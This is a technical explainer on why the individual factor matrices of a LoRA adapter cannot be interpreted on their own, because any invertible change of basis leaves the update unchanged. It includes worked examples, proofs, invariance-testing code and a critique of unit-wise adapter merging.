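# Why the Individual Matrices of a LoRA Adapter Cannot Be Read on Their Own

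## What a LoRA adapter stores and why its two matrices are not unique

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network without changing its original weights. Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns the list of numbers entering a layer into the list leaving it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of these matrices. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed freezing the matrices and training a small correction beside each one. Each correction is called a LoRA adapter, though people also use the term for the whole file of corrections to one model.

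*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), reports that fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 with LoRA takes 37.7 million LoRA parameters and reduces the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA has become the standard way to fine-tune large models on modest hardware. Because an adapter is so small, it also seems like a good place to find out what fine-tuning changed, and the most direct way to try is to read its matrices.

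### The two factors and the obvious way to read them

Call the frozen weight matrix W₀, and let it have d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA adds to it an update

ΔW = (α/r)BA,

where A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number that the user picks, commonly 8 or 32. The scale α/r is a constant, with α also chosen before training. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the update has about 16.8 million entries, while the two factors together have 65,536.

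Given an input x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + (α/r)B(Ax). The adapter's share of this happens in two steps. A turns the long input into just r numbers, the bottleneck activations Ax, and B turns those r numbers into a vector as long as the layer's output. Write aᵢ for row i of A and bᵢ for column i of B. Then, leaving the scale aside,

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ.

In this formula, aᵢ·x is large when the input points along aᵢ, so aᵢ seems to describe what unit i detects. The layer then adds bᵢ, multiplied by aᵢ·x, to its output, so bᵢ seems to describe the unit's response. On this reading, an adapter of rank 8 would consist of eight detectors with eight responses, and interpreting it would mean examining them one at a time.

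Training usually begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero and fine-tuning starts from exactly the pretrained model. When training ends, the user can add ΔW to W₀ and delete the factors without changing the layer's outputs. Subtracting W₀ from the merged matrix recovers ΔW, but it doesn't show which B and A produced it.

### One update, two descriptions

An example with three inputs, three outputs and rank 2 is small enough to check by hand. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that the constant scale α/r can be absorbed into either factor, so the formulas from here on set it to 1.

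```
B = | 2  1 |     A = | 1  0  0 |     BA = | 2  1  0 |
    | 1  2 |         | 0  1  0 |          | 1  2  0 |
    | 0  0 |                              | 0  0  0 |
```

Read in the obvious way, unit 1 detects input 1 and writes (2, 1, 0), and unit 2 detects input 2 and writes (1, 2, 0). Now take a different pair of factors:

```
B' = | 2  3 |    A' = | 1 -1  0 |    B'A' = | 2  1  0 |
     | 1  3 |         | 0  1  0 |           | 1  2  0 |
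     | 0  0 |                               | 0  0  0 |
```

The product is the same matrix, so the model is unchanged. But unit 1 now detects input 1 minus input 2, while still writing (2, 1, 0). Unit 2 detects the same input as before but now writes (3, 3, 0) instead of (1, 2, 0).

The bottleneck activations also differ. For the input x = (1, 1, 0), both units have activation 1 with the original factors, and the output is (2, 1, 0) + (1, 2, 0) = (3, 3, 0). With the new factors, unit 1 has activation 0 and unit 2 has activation 1, and the output is again (3, 3, 0). Someone who logged activations would report that unit 1 responds to this input in one model but not in the other, even though the two models give the same output for every input.

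The second pair came from the first by a general recipe. Take any invertible r × r matrix R and insert RR⁻¹, which is the identity matrix, between the factors:

BA = B(RR⁻¹)A = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A therefore leaves the update unchanged. In the example, R has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and R⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). R changes the basis of the r-dimensional space between the two factors, and the resulting changes to B and A cancel when the matrices are multiplied.

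The identity is old linear algebra. Mishra, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization*, used it nine years before LoRA, for problems such as filling in the missing entries of a table of film ratings. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, apply it to LoRA and conclude that an adapter's update corresponds to a whole class of equivalent factor pairs and not to any one of them. They also suggest why the matter can go unnoticed. Within a single training run the factors are internal variables of one optimizer, and nothing outside depends on which pair it happens to hold. The ambiguity starts to matter when somebody takes the factors out and uses them for something else. (Chen and colleagues have in mind averaging adapters from several computers, but interpretation is an equally good case.)

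### What a change of basis can do

Units can still be interpreted after some choices of R, but not after others. The table shows how five choices affect unit 1 of the example.

| Change of basis | Rows of R | First row of A becomes | First column of B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Rescaling | (10, 0), (0, 1) | (0.1, 0, 0) | (20, 10, 0) |
| Sign flip | (−1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |
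| Permutation | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Rotation by 45° | (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (2.12, 2.12, 0) |
| Shear | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

Rescaling can make a row of A ten times shorter and the matching column of B ten times longer, so a row's length alone carries no information. A sign flip turns "detects this and writes that" into "detects the opposite and writes the opposite". A permutation only renumbers the units. Kim observes that the individual terms bᵢaᵢᵀ stay the same up to scale and label under all of these changes, so a reader who allowed for scale, sign and order could still examine the units one by one.

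Rotations and shears mix the terms, and relabelling cannot undo this. They are also the typical case. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues note in *The GL(r) Gauge Symmetry of LoRA* that permutations form a set of measure zero among the invertible matrices, so a randomly drawn R is a permutation with probability zero. A method that aligns two adapters by finding the best matching between their units therefore accounts for only a negligible part of the freedom in choosing R.

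*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) measures the difference in bytes. It scrambles the factors of a synthetic rank-4 adapter with a dense R, which leaves the update unchanged, and then tries to undo the scrambling. Aligning the factors by signed reordering or by rotation left the stored size at 6,162 bytes, while aligning them over all invertible R reduced it to 2,744. The paper also tests a public rank-8 adapter for the language model Qwen3, where the best change of basis saved 857 bytes out of 4,287,504. Real adapters therefore have this freedom too, but it does very little to help compress them.

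The first row of R⁻¹A is a weighted sum of the rows of A, with weights from the first row of R⁻¹. The first row of an invertible matrix can be any list of numbers that are not all zero, so the first row of A can become any non-zero combination of the original rows. In the example, it can become (p, q, 0) for any p and q that are not both zero, but it can never become (0, 0, 1).

### Why there are no other equivalent pairs

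The identity shows that every R gives an equivalent pair. It does not show the converse, that every equivalent pair comes from some R, but this also holds when the factors have full rank. Full rank here means that no column of B is a linear combination of the other columns, and no row of A is a linear combination of the other rows.

Suppose that BA = B′A′ and that all four factors have full rank. The r × r matrix A′A′ᵀ is then invertible. Multiply both sides on the right by A′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹. On the right-hand side everything but B′ cancels, which leaves

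B′ = BR, with R = AA′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹.

This R must be invertible, because B′ = BR has rank r, and BR would have lower rank if R were singular. Substituting BR for B′ in the original equation gives BA = BRA′. Since the columns of B are independent, B cancels from the left, so A = RA′ and A′ = R⁻¹A. R is also unique. If BR = BS, then B(R − S) = 0, so R = S because the columns of B are independent.

For the two pairs in the example, the formula for R gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), as expected.

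The result also lets us count exactly how much freedom there is in choosing the factors for a given update. The factors hold r(d_in + d_out) numbers, and R has r² entries, which can vary freely so long as R stays invertible. That leaves r(d_in + d_out) − r² numbers to describe the update. *On the analysis of optimization with fixed-rank matrices* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure, written (m + n − k)k, as the dimension of the set of m × n matrices of rank k. In the example, the factors store 12 numbers, and subtracting the 4 entries of R leaves 8 to describe the update. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, R has 64 entries and the factors store 65,536 numbers, so the freedom is about 0.1% of the total.

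Although that percentage is small, a suitable choice of the 64 numbers can change every entry in both files, because the numbers act on all of A and all of B at once. A reader therefore cannot avoid the problem by skipping 64 particular entries.

The proof needed full rank, which at least one factor lacks if the update has rank below r. The identity still holds in that case, but some equivalent pairs are not connected by any R. For example, if the second column of B is zero, the second row of A has no effect on the update and may point at an input that the update ignores. A freshly initialized adapter is the extreme case, since B is zero and every A gives the same update. If both factors lack full rank, the R connecting two pairs may not be unique either. Trained factors are seldom exactly rank-deficient, though they can come close.

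### Gauge freedom and non-identifiability

In physics, gauge freedom means that the variables describing a system can change while the system itself stays the same. For example, adding ten volts to the potential at every point of a circuit changes no current, because currents depend only on differences in potential between points. The LoRA literature has borrowed the term and calls replacing (B, A) with (BR, R⁻¹A) a gauge transformation. In this analogy, a single row of A corresponds to the potential at a single point.

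Statisticians call a parameter non-identifiable if different values of it lead to identical predictions, so that no amount of data could settle which value is right. *PRISM* (Wang and Zhang) applies the term to the LoRA factorization. This is a stronger claim than saying that the rows of A are noisy or hard to estimate. Anyone can read row 1 of A from the file to full numerical precision, but that row doesn't correspond to any fact about the model.

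When the loss depends on the two factors only through their product, it cannot explain why training settles on one pair rather than another with the same product. Karuturi and colleagues show that, in this case, the loss has exactly r² flat directions at every critical point (a point where the slope is zero). Changing the factors along these directions leaves the loss unchanged.

The path that training takes depends on the factorization, even though the loss depends only on the product. Li and colleagues illustrate this with factors that are single numbers x and y and a loss of ½(xy − 1)². The pairs (2, 2) and (1, 4) have the same product and so the same loss. Yet one step of gradient descent with step size η takes (2, 2) to (2 − 6η, 2 − 6η) and (1, 4) to (1 − 12η, 4 − 3η), and the new products differ. The final pair may therefore carry some trace of the path taken, but that falls well short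 of showing that its rows are meaningful units. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that judging components one by one makes sense only if training breaks the symmetry, and it modifies the training procedure to do so.

### Row space, column space and singular directions

Some properties of an adapter, including its row space and column space, do not depend on the choice of factors. The row space of an update is the set of input directions it responds to, and an input at right angles to all of them produces no change in the output. The column space is the set of output directions the update can change. In the example, the row space is the plane of inputs 1 and 2, and the column space is the plane of outputs 1 and 2. The row of A could therefore become (p, q, 0) but never (0, 0, 1), because the update does not respond to input 3.

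When the factors have full rank, the rows of A span the row space and the columns of B span the column space. A change of basis picks different vectors that span the same two spaces. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves this using projectors. The projector onto the column space of B is B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, which keeps the part of a vector inside the space and removes the rest. If BR replaces B, every R cancels and the projector stays the same. In the example, both versions of B give the projector that keeps outputs 1 and 2 and deletes output 3.

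The subspaces show where an update reads and writes, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) also shows which input goes to which output and how strongly. The SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where v is an input direction and u is an output direction, both of length one, and σ is a non-negative strength. An input along v comes out along u, σ times as long. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The columns of B and the rows of A need not be perpendicular. In the example, the two columns of B are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), which are far from perpendicular.

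In the example, the update turns (1, 1, 0) into (3, 3, 0) and leaves (1, −1, 0) unchanged, so it has a term of strength 3 for the sum of the first two inputs and a term of strength 1 for their difference. The 45° rotation in the table already gave the first term, with the strength 3 folded into the column of B. The shear was more misleading because it paired the row (1, −1, 0), which lies along a singular direction, with the output (2, 1, 0), which does not.

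All equivalent factor pairs have the same SVD, since it depends only on their product, and it can be computed from the factors without forming the full matrix. The SVD is nearly unique. Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026) note in *GPart* that if the strengths are all different, the only remaining freedom is to flip the signs of u and v together. If two strengths are equal, their directions can rotate among themselves. The SVD can also serve as a canonical form, a rule that picks one representative from all the equivalent pairs. Mishra and colleagues describe the usual way of doing this, which gives each factor the square root of every strength.

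The strengths also show how much of its nominal rank an adapter uses. One measure is the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It equals r when all r strengths are the same and approaches 1 when a single term dominates. Li and colleagues report LoRA updates to the language model LLaMA2-7B, trained with r = 32 on commonsense reasoning tasks, with a stable rank close to 1. The A matrix of such an adapter has 32 rows that could be read one by one, but the update consists mostly of a single term.

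## Checking whether a measurement describes the adapter or only its factorization

An update's singular values do not depend on how it is factored, whereas the length of a row of A does. For many other quantities, it is harder to guess whether the factorization matters, but a short test will show whether it does.

Two equivalent factor pairs give the same output for every input, so the model behaves identically with either pair. If a quantity changes under some R, it differs between equivalent pairs, so it is a property of the representation and cannot be evidence about behaviour.

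*Learning on LoRAs* (2024) states the condition formally for functions that take a whole adapter as input. A function f is invariant if

f(B₁R₁, R₁⁻¹A₁, …, B_L R_L, R_L⁻¹A_L) = f(B₁, A₁, …, B_L, A_L)

for all invertible matrices R₁, …, R_L, one for each of the L adapted weight matrices. These matrices are independent of each other. Comparing row 3 of A in one layer with row 3 of A in the next therefore fails the test immediately, because nothing ties the numbering in one layer to the numbering in another.

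Since some R connects any two full-rank pairs with the same product, a quantity that no R can change is a function of ΔW alone, as Kim points out. A quick test is whether you can compute the quantity from the original and merged weights, without the adapter file. If you can, it is invariant. The norm of A fails this test because you can't recover A from those weights.

The full-rank condition matters because in a freshly initialized adapter, no R changes the row space of A, yet the update is zero, so the row space is unrelated to what the model does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that the equivalence extends to rank-deficient factors for any quantity that varies continuously with the factors. The row space of A is not such a quantity, because it abruptly loses a dimension when a row shrinks to zero.

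### Substituting BR and R⁻¹A

We can run the test algebraically by writing the quantity as a formula in B and A, replacing every B with BR and every A with R⁻¹A, and checking whether R cancels.

The squared norm ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of A. It equals tr(AAᵀ), where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A turns this into tr(R⁻¹AAᵀR⁻ᵀ), where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of R⁻¹. R does not generally cancel in this expression, so ‖A‖² can change. ‖BA‖² stays the same because BRR⁻¹A = BA.

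The shear from the running example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), shows how large the changes can be.

| Quantity | Original factors | After the shear |
|---|---|---|
| ‖A‖² | 2 | 3 |
| ‖B‖² | 10 | 23 |
| Singular values of A | 1, 1 | 1.618, 0.618 |
| Singular values of B | 3, 1 | 4.754, 0.631 |
| Cosine between the rows of A | 0 | −0.707 |
| Cosine between the columns of B | 0.8 | 0.949 |
| ‖ΔW‖² | 10 | 10 |
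| Singular values of ΔW | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

With the original factors, B has the same singular values as ΔW because the rows of A happen to be perpendicular and of length one, so multiplying B by A leaves its singular values unchanged. In the second pair, the singular values of B differ from those of ΔW, so a reader cannot rely on B alone to find the singular values of the update.

The singular vectors of a single factor can mislead even more. After the shear, the strongest input direction of A is about (0.53, −0.85, 0), which is close to the direction the update responds to least, (0.71, −0.71, 0). The update responds most strongly to (0.71, 0.71, 0).

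Other quantities contain B or A on its own and are invariant anyway. The projector onto the column space, P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, is the standard case. Replacing B by BR gives

P′ = BR (RᵀBᵀBR)⁻¹ RᵀBᵀ
 = BR · R⁻¹(BᵀB)⁻¹R⁻ᵀ · RᵀBᵀ
 = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ = P.

The second line rewrites the inverse of the product as the product of the inverses in reverse order, which is valid because Rᵀ, BᵀB and R are all square and invertible when B has full column rank. The same steps show that replacing A with R⁻¹A does not change Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, the projector onto the row space.

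The principal angles between two adapters' column spaces follow from this. To compute them, choose an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length one) for each space and put the basis vectors in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. Choosing a different orthonormal basis rotates the columns of Q₁ or Q₂, which does not change those singular values.

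*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses this construction because its similarity measure must treat B and BR as identical. The measure is the average squared cosine, computed as ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² divided by the smaller of the two ranks. It is 1 if the spaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. *SAD-LoRA* (2026) uses one minus this average as a training loss to pull an adapter's column space towards a target.

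The *Asymmetry* paper obtains its basis for A from the singular vectors of A, which depend on the factorization. The result is still invariant because the full set of r vectors spans the same row space under every factorization. Keeping only the top few would break the invariance. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) extracts top directions from the stored A and B matrices of 500 adapters, and acknowledges that its analysis is not invariant for this reason.

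Gradients need the same care, since pruning methods often rank units by them. If the loss depends on the factors only through BA, a change of basis turns the gradient with respect to A, call it D_A, into RᵀD_A, and turns D_B into D_B R⁻ᵀ. Setting R to ten times the identity makes one gradient ten times larger and the other ten times smaller. Kim derives an invariant replacement,

tr((BᵀB)⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹D_Bᵀ D_B) − tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹Ψᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹Ψ), with Ψ = D_A Aᵀ.

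In the first term, (BᵀB)⁻¹ becomes R⁻¹(BᵀB)⁻¹R⁻ᵀ, and its R factors cancel those from D_A inside the trace. The R factors cancel the same way in the other two terms. The square root of the full expression is the length of the loss gradient with respect to ΔW, counting only directions in which ΔW can move while keeping rank r. This is a single number for the whole update, so it doesn't measure individual units.

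### Testing with random changes of basis

When a measurement is too long to work through on paper, such as a ranking produced by a pipeline of several programs, we can draw a random R, apply it to the factors and recompute the measurement. The following Python code does this for any function f of the two factors.

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def random_R(r, low=0.5, high=2.0):
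    Q1, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((r, r)))
    Q2, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((r, r)))
    s = np.exp(rng.uniform(np.log(low), np.log(high), r))
    return Q1 @ np.diag(s) @ Q2

def compare(f, B, A):
    R = random_R(A.shape[0])
    B2, A2 = B @ R, np.linalg.solve(R, A)
    x = rng.standard_normal((A.shape[1], 5))
    assert np.allclose(B2 @ (A2 @ x), B @ (A @ x))
    return f(B, A), f(B2, A2)
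```

The assertion comes before the comparison to catch errors in the transformation. If the two pairs give different outputs on the test inputs, the transformation is wrong, and we can't conclude anything about f from a difference in its values. Kim makes the same check on the whole model's outputs and discards any run that fails it.

If even one R changes f, then f depends on the factorization. *LoRA-Muon* uses only a rescaling to show this for the steps of Spectron, another optimizer for low-rank factors. If one R leaves f unchanged, another could still change it. But when f is a ratio of polynomials in the entries of the factors, either every R leaves it unchanged or almost every R changes it, so a single random draw will reveal any dependence on the factorization with probability one. Rankings and thresholds need several draws, because they can stay the same by chance when the underlying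 scores change. It helps to look at those scores too.

Testing only with random rotations for R can miss measurements that depend on the factorization. Rotations are easy to generate and cause no numerical trouble, but they preserve lengths, so ‖A‖, ‖B‖ and the singular values of each factor pass the test even though they depend on the factorization. In the running example, the 45° rotation leaves ‖A‖² at 2, while rescaling or shear changes it. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* gives some idea of how much rotations leave out in practice. Rotating the factors of the public Qwen3 adapter saved 64 bytes, while rebalancing their scales saved 838, close to the 857 saved by the best change of basis.

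At the other extreme, a matrix filled with random numbers is almost always invertible but can be close to singular, which makes its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, very large. Rounding errors in BR and R⁻¹A grow roughly in proportion to the condition number, so an invariant quantity may appear to change. The code avoids this by building R from two random rotations with a moderate stretch between them. Stretch factors between 0.5 and 2 keep the condition number at or below 4. Many adapter files store numbers to only two or three significant digits, so it helps to convert the factors to 64-bit precision first.

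Kim recommends testing three ranges of scale: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. Testing only the narrowest range would understate the problem, and a critic could dismiss a failure as artificial if only the widest range were tested. Kim scales each component separately, but the same ranges can be used for the singular values of a general R, which gives condition numbers of up to 4, 16 and 80.

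Kim also ran the audit on six trained LoRA adapters, three of rank 16 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and three of rank 8 for detecting paraphrases. The measurement was the size of the loss gradient at each unit, and the change of basis only rescaled the units. The rescaling changed no predictions, but of the twelve units with the largest gradients, a median of only five stayed in the top twelve on the first task and four on the second.

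Pruning the lowest-ranked quarter of the units then removed a different set of units. The median overlap between the two sets, measured as shared units divided by all units in either set, was 0.40 on the first task and 0.46 on the second. Accuracy after pruning differed by a median of only 0.34 percentage points on the first task and zero on the second. Someone who judged the ranking by accuracy after pruning might have concluded that it identified the unimportant units, even though quite different sets did about equally well.

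### Which common measurements pass

The table assumes factors of full rank. The output embedding mentioned in the table is the matrix that turns a language model's final internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a column of B by this matrix produces a list of tokens that the column seems to promote.

| Measurement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual entries of A or B | Dependent | R mixes the rows of A and the columns of B |
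| Length of a row of A or column of B | Dependent | Rescaling a unit moves length from one factor to the other |
| ‖A‖, ‖B‖ | Dependent | Rescaling and shear change both |
| Cosines between rows of A | Dependent | A shear can tilt one row towards another |
| A single bottleneck activation | Dependent | Ax becomes R⁻¹Ax |
| Tokens read off a column of B through the output embedding | Dependent | The column can become any non-zero combination of the columns |
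| Singular values and vectors of A or B alone | Dependent | R stretches each factor separately |
| Size of the gradient for A or B | Dependent | The gradients become RᵀD_A and D_B R⁻ᵀ |
| Distance between two stored factor pairs | Dependent | Two files for the same model can be far apart |
| ΔW, its entries and its norm | Invariant | BRR⁻¹A = BA |
| Singular values and stable rank of ΔW | Invariant | They are functions of ΔW |
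| Singular directions of ΔW | Invariant up to joint sign flips, if the strengths differ | They are functions of ΔW |
| The adapter's output BAx for an input x | Invariant | It depends only on the product |
| Row space, column space and their projectors | Invariant | R cancels in the projector formula |
| Principal angles between two adapters | Invariant | They depend only on the two subspaces |
| Inner product or cosine of two updates | Invariant | Both updates are invariant |

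The token lists depend on the factorization, which readers can miss because the lists are so easy to read. Flipping the sign of one unit swaps the tokens its column promotes most with those it suppresses most. Other choices of R can replace the column with a blend of several, and the resulting list may look just as coherent.

The effect of deleting a unit also depends on the factorization, even though deletion sounds like an experiment on the model. Deleting unit i subtracts the term bᵢaᵢᵀ from the update. Kim proves that, for r of at least 2, a change of basis can give this term any size from the smallest singular value of ΔW upwards. In the running example, deleting unit 1 removes a matrix of norm 2.24 from the original update. After a shear with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1), deleting unit 1 removes a matrix of norm 224 from the same update, whose own norm is only 3.16. Before the deletion,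 the other unit cancelled nearly all of this matrix.

### Measurements that only some changes of basis affect

Several quantities are stable under one kind of R and not under another, which is why a narrow test can pass them.

| Quantity | Reordering units | Rescaling units | Rotation | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute entries of A | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| List of the products ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖, in any order | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
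| ‖A‖ and the singular values of A | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Singular values of ΔW | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The list of products ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖ stays the same when length moves between the factors, but it can change under a rotation. Each product measures the size of one term bᵢaᵢᵀ, and a rotation replaces those terms with different ones. In Kim's audit, balancing each unit so that its row and column had equal length restored perfect agreement between the top-twelve lists. This shows that balancing removes the effect of rescaling, but it does not protect against a change of basis that mixes units.

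It is legitimate to test a measurement against fewer choices of R when something has restricted R. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* trains with random noise in the factors and ties the amount of noise to each unit. A general R would turn this noise into a form that the method does not allow. The allowed choices of R still include rescaling, which does not affect which units the method prunes. An ordinary LoRA file has no such restriction on R.

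Another approach is to convert the factors to a canonical form before measuring. If that form were unique, anything computed from it would be invariant. The form based on the SVD is only almost unique, so some quantities computed from it are not invariant. For example, the sum of the entries in a canonical column changes sign when the column's sign is flipped, but the sum of their squares is invariant if the singular values are all different.

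When a measurement involves two adapters, each needs its own R. Li and colleagues show why in their atlas, using DARE, a method for merging models that deletes random entries of each update before adding the updates together. They applied it to the stored factors instead of the updates. Rescaling the units of both adapters by the same amounts left the merged result unchanged to fifteen decimal places, but rescaling only one adapter changed it substantially. Nothing makes separately trained adapters share the same R, so only the second test is realistic.

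### The inner product of two updates

Many comparisons between adapters need only the inner product ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩, which multiplies matching entries of the two updates and adds the results. The norm of an update is the square root of its inner product with itself. Dividing the inner product of two updates by both norms gives their cosine, and the squared distance between them is ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₁⟩ − 2⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ + ⟨ΔW₂, ΔW₂⟩.

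Forming two matrices of 16.8 million entries for this would be wasteful. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, give the calculation from the factors. The scale α/r has to return here, because two adapters may have different scales. Call the scales s₁ and s₂. Then

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr(ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂)
 = s₁s₂ tr(A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂)
 = s₁s₂ tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)].

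The last step moves A₁ᵀ from the front of the product to the end, which doesn't change the trace. If both adapters have rank r, the two matrices in parentheses are only r × r, though the formula also works for different ranks. For 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrices and rank 8, the formula takes about 524,000 multiplications, compared with about 285 million to form both updates and multiply them entry by entry. For adapters that change many weight matrices, the total is the sum of the results over all of them.

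The formula gives the same value if we refactor the first adapter with R and the second with an unrelated matrix S. The first parenthesis becomes Rᵀ(B₁ᵀB₂)S and the second becomes S⁻¹(A₂A₁ᵀ)R⁻ᵀ. S cancels in the middle, and R cancels because moving Rᵀ to the end of the product doesn't change the trace.

The two factor pairs of the running example can stand in for two adapters.

```
BᵀB' = | 5  9 |    A'Aᵀ = | 1 -1 |    product = | 5  4 |
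       | 4  9 |           | 0  1 |              | 4  5 |
```

The trace is 10 and each update has a squared norm of 10, so the cosine between the updates is 1 and the distance is 0, as they should be for identical models. Comparing the stored factors instead gives a cosine of 0.82 between the two A matrices and 0.92 between the two B matrices, and a distance of 2.45 between the pairs. Flipping the sign of every unit would make both cosines between the original and flipped factors −1, although the models would still be identical.

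Distances between factor pairs are also unreliable for adapters with different updates. Mandica and colleagues show that changes of equal size to the factors can change the update by different amounts, depending on the current values of A and B, so no single constant converts distances between factors into distances between updates.

### Invariant measurements can still be uninformative

Invariance is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a measurement. The entry in row 17 and column 300 of ΔW is invariant, and so is the sum of all the entries, but neither necessarily corresponds to anything worth knowing about the model.

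Bao and colleagues provide a more realistic example. They fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, either on examples of complying with harmful requests or on harmless data, and tried to identify the harmful adapters from their weights. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The norm of the update scored 0.71, and a method based on the SVD of the weight changes scored 0.59. Their own method, which uses inner products to locate an unknown update relative to reference adapters trained for known purposes, scored 0.91. All three methods are functions of ΔW, so their scores differ because some reveal more about the training objective than others.

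An invariant number can also be misread. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters trained on individual documents, points out that LoRA's parametrization sets a reference value for the cosine between two updates. Suppose two adapters start from different random A matrices, receive the same gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, and keep A close to its starting value. Each update is then roughly that gradient restricted to a random r-dimensional subspace of the inputs, and the average cosine between the two updates is about r/d_in, or 0.002 for rank 8 and 4,096 inputs. A cosine this small therefore doesn't show that two adapters learned unrelated things, because they could have received the same gradient.

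## Reading single rows and columns as units of behaviour

Several published methods work directly with the stored factors. Some treat row i of A and column i of B as one meaningful unit, and others measure the sizes of A and B separately. All of these quantities change under some choices of R. Some of the studies' conclusions may still be correct because they rest on other evidence.

### LoRA-LEGO and the "minimal semantic unit"

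People who have trained one adapter per task often want to merge them into one. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Merging LoRAs Like Playing LEGO*, proposed a method called LoRA-LEGO that merges adapters unit by unit. They join row i of A and column i of B into one vector, sᵢ = [aᵢ, bᵢ], which they call a minimal semantic unit. They describe each unit as holding a distinct part of what the adapter can do.

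They support this with two identities: reordering the rows of A and the columns of B in the same way leaves BA unchanged, and stacking the units of two adapters gives one larger adapter whose update is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Both identities are correct, but neither singles out the stored units. Stacking works just as well if B₁R and R⁻¹A₁ replace B₁ and A₁, for any invertible R, and reordering is the case where R is a permutation matrix. The adapters in the main experiments have rank 6, so there are 720 ways to reorder their units, while a general R has 36 entries that can vary continuously.

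For each adapted weight matrix, LoRA-LEGO merges adapters in four steps:

1. Put the units of all the adapters into one pool.
2. Divide the pool into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that tries to minimize the total squared distance between each vector and the mean of its cluster.
3. Split each cluster's mean back into a row and a column, which gives a merged adapter of rank k.
4. Lengthen each mean to match the typical length of the vectors in its cluster, and multiply the adapter's output by √(r/k).

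The squared distance between two units is ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² + ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖². If we make every A ten times smaller and every B ten times larger, the second term dominates, and k-means groups the units almost entirely by their output vectors b. The opposite rescaling makes it group them by their input vectors a. Sign flips are a bigger problem, because [a, b] and [−a, −b] contribute the same term baᵀ to the update but point in opposite directions and average to zero.

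The running example shows the effect. Suppose we merge the adapter with an exact copy of itself into a new adapter of rank 2. The best clustering pairs each unit with its duplicate, and the merged adapter has the original update. Now flip the signs of both units in the copy, which leaves the copy's own update unchanged. The best clustering puts the two original units in one cluster and the two flipped units in the other. The first mean has the row (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the column (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the second has the same numbers with minus signs. The merged update is

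```
| 1.5  1.5  0 |
| 1.5  1.5  0 |
| 0    0    0 |
```

This matrix still responds to the sum of inputs 1 and 2 with strength 3, but it has lost the term for their difference. Step 4 cannot restore that term because it only multiplies the matrix by a number.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on trained adapters for the language model Llama-2-7B. They averaged each adapter with a randomly reordered copy of itself, using (A + PA)/2 and (B + BPᵀ)/2, where P is a permutation matrix. The average score over seven language tasks fell from 69.7 to 65.2. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, it fell from 77.3 to 60.4, though two other tasks improved slightly. Multiplying out the averaged factors gives

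½BA + ¼B(P + Pᵀ)A,

so half of the update has given way to rows paired with the wrong columns. They conclude that units need to be aligned before merging. This is sound as far as it goes, but the same problem arises for every other R. Had they flipped all the signs instead of reordering the units, both averages would have been zero and the adapter would have vanished.

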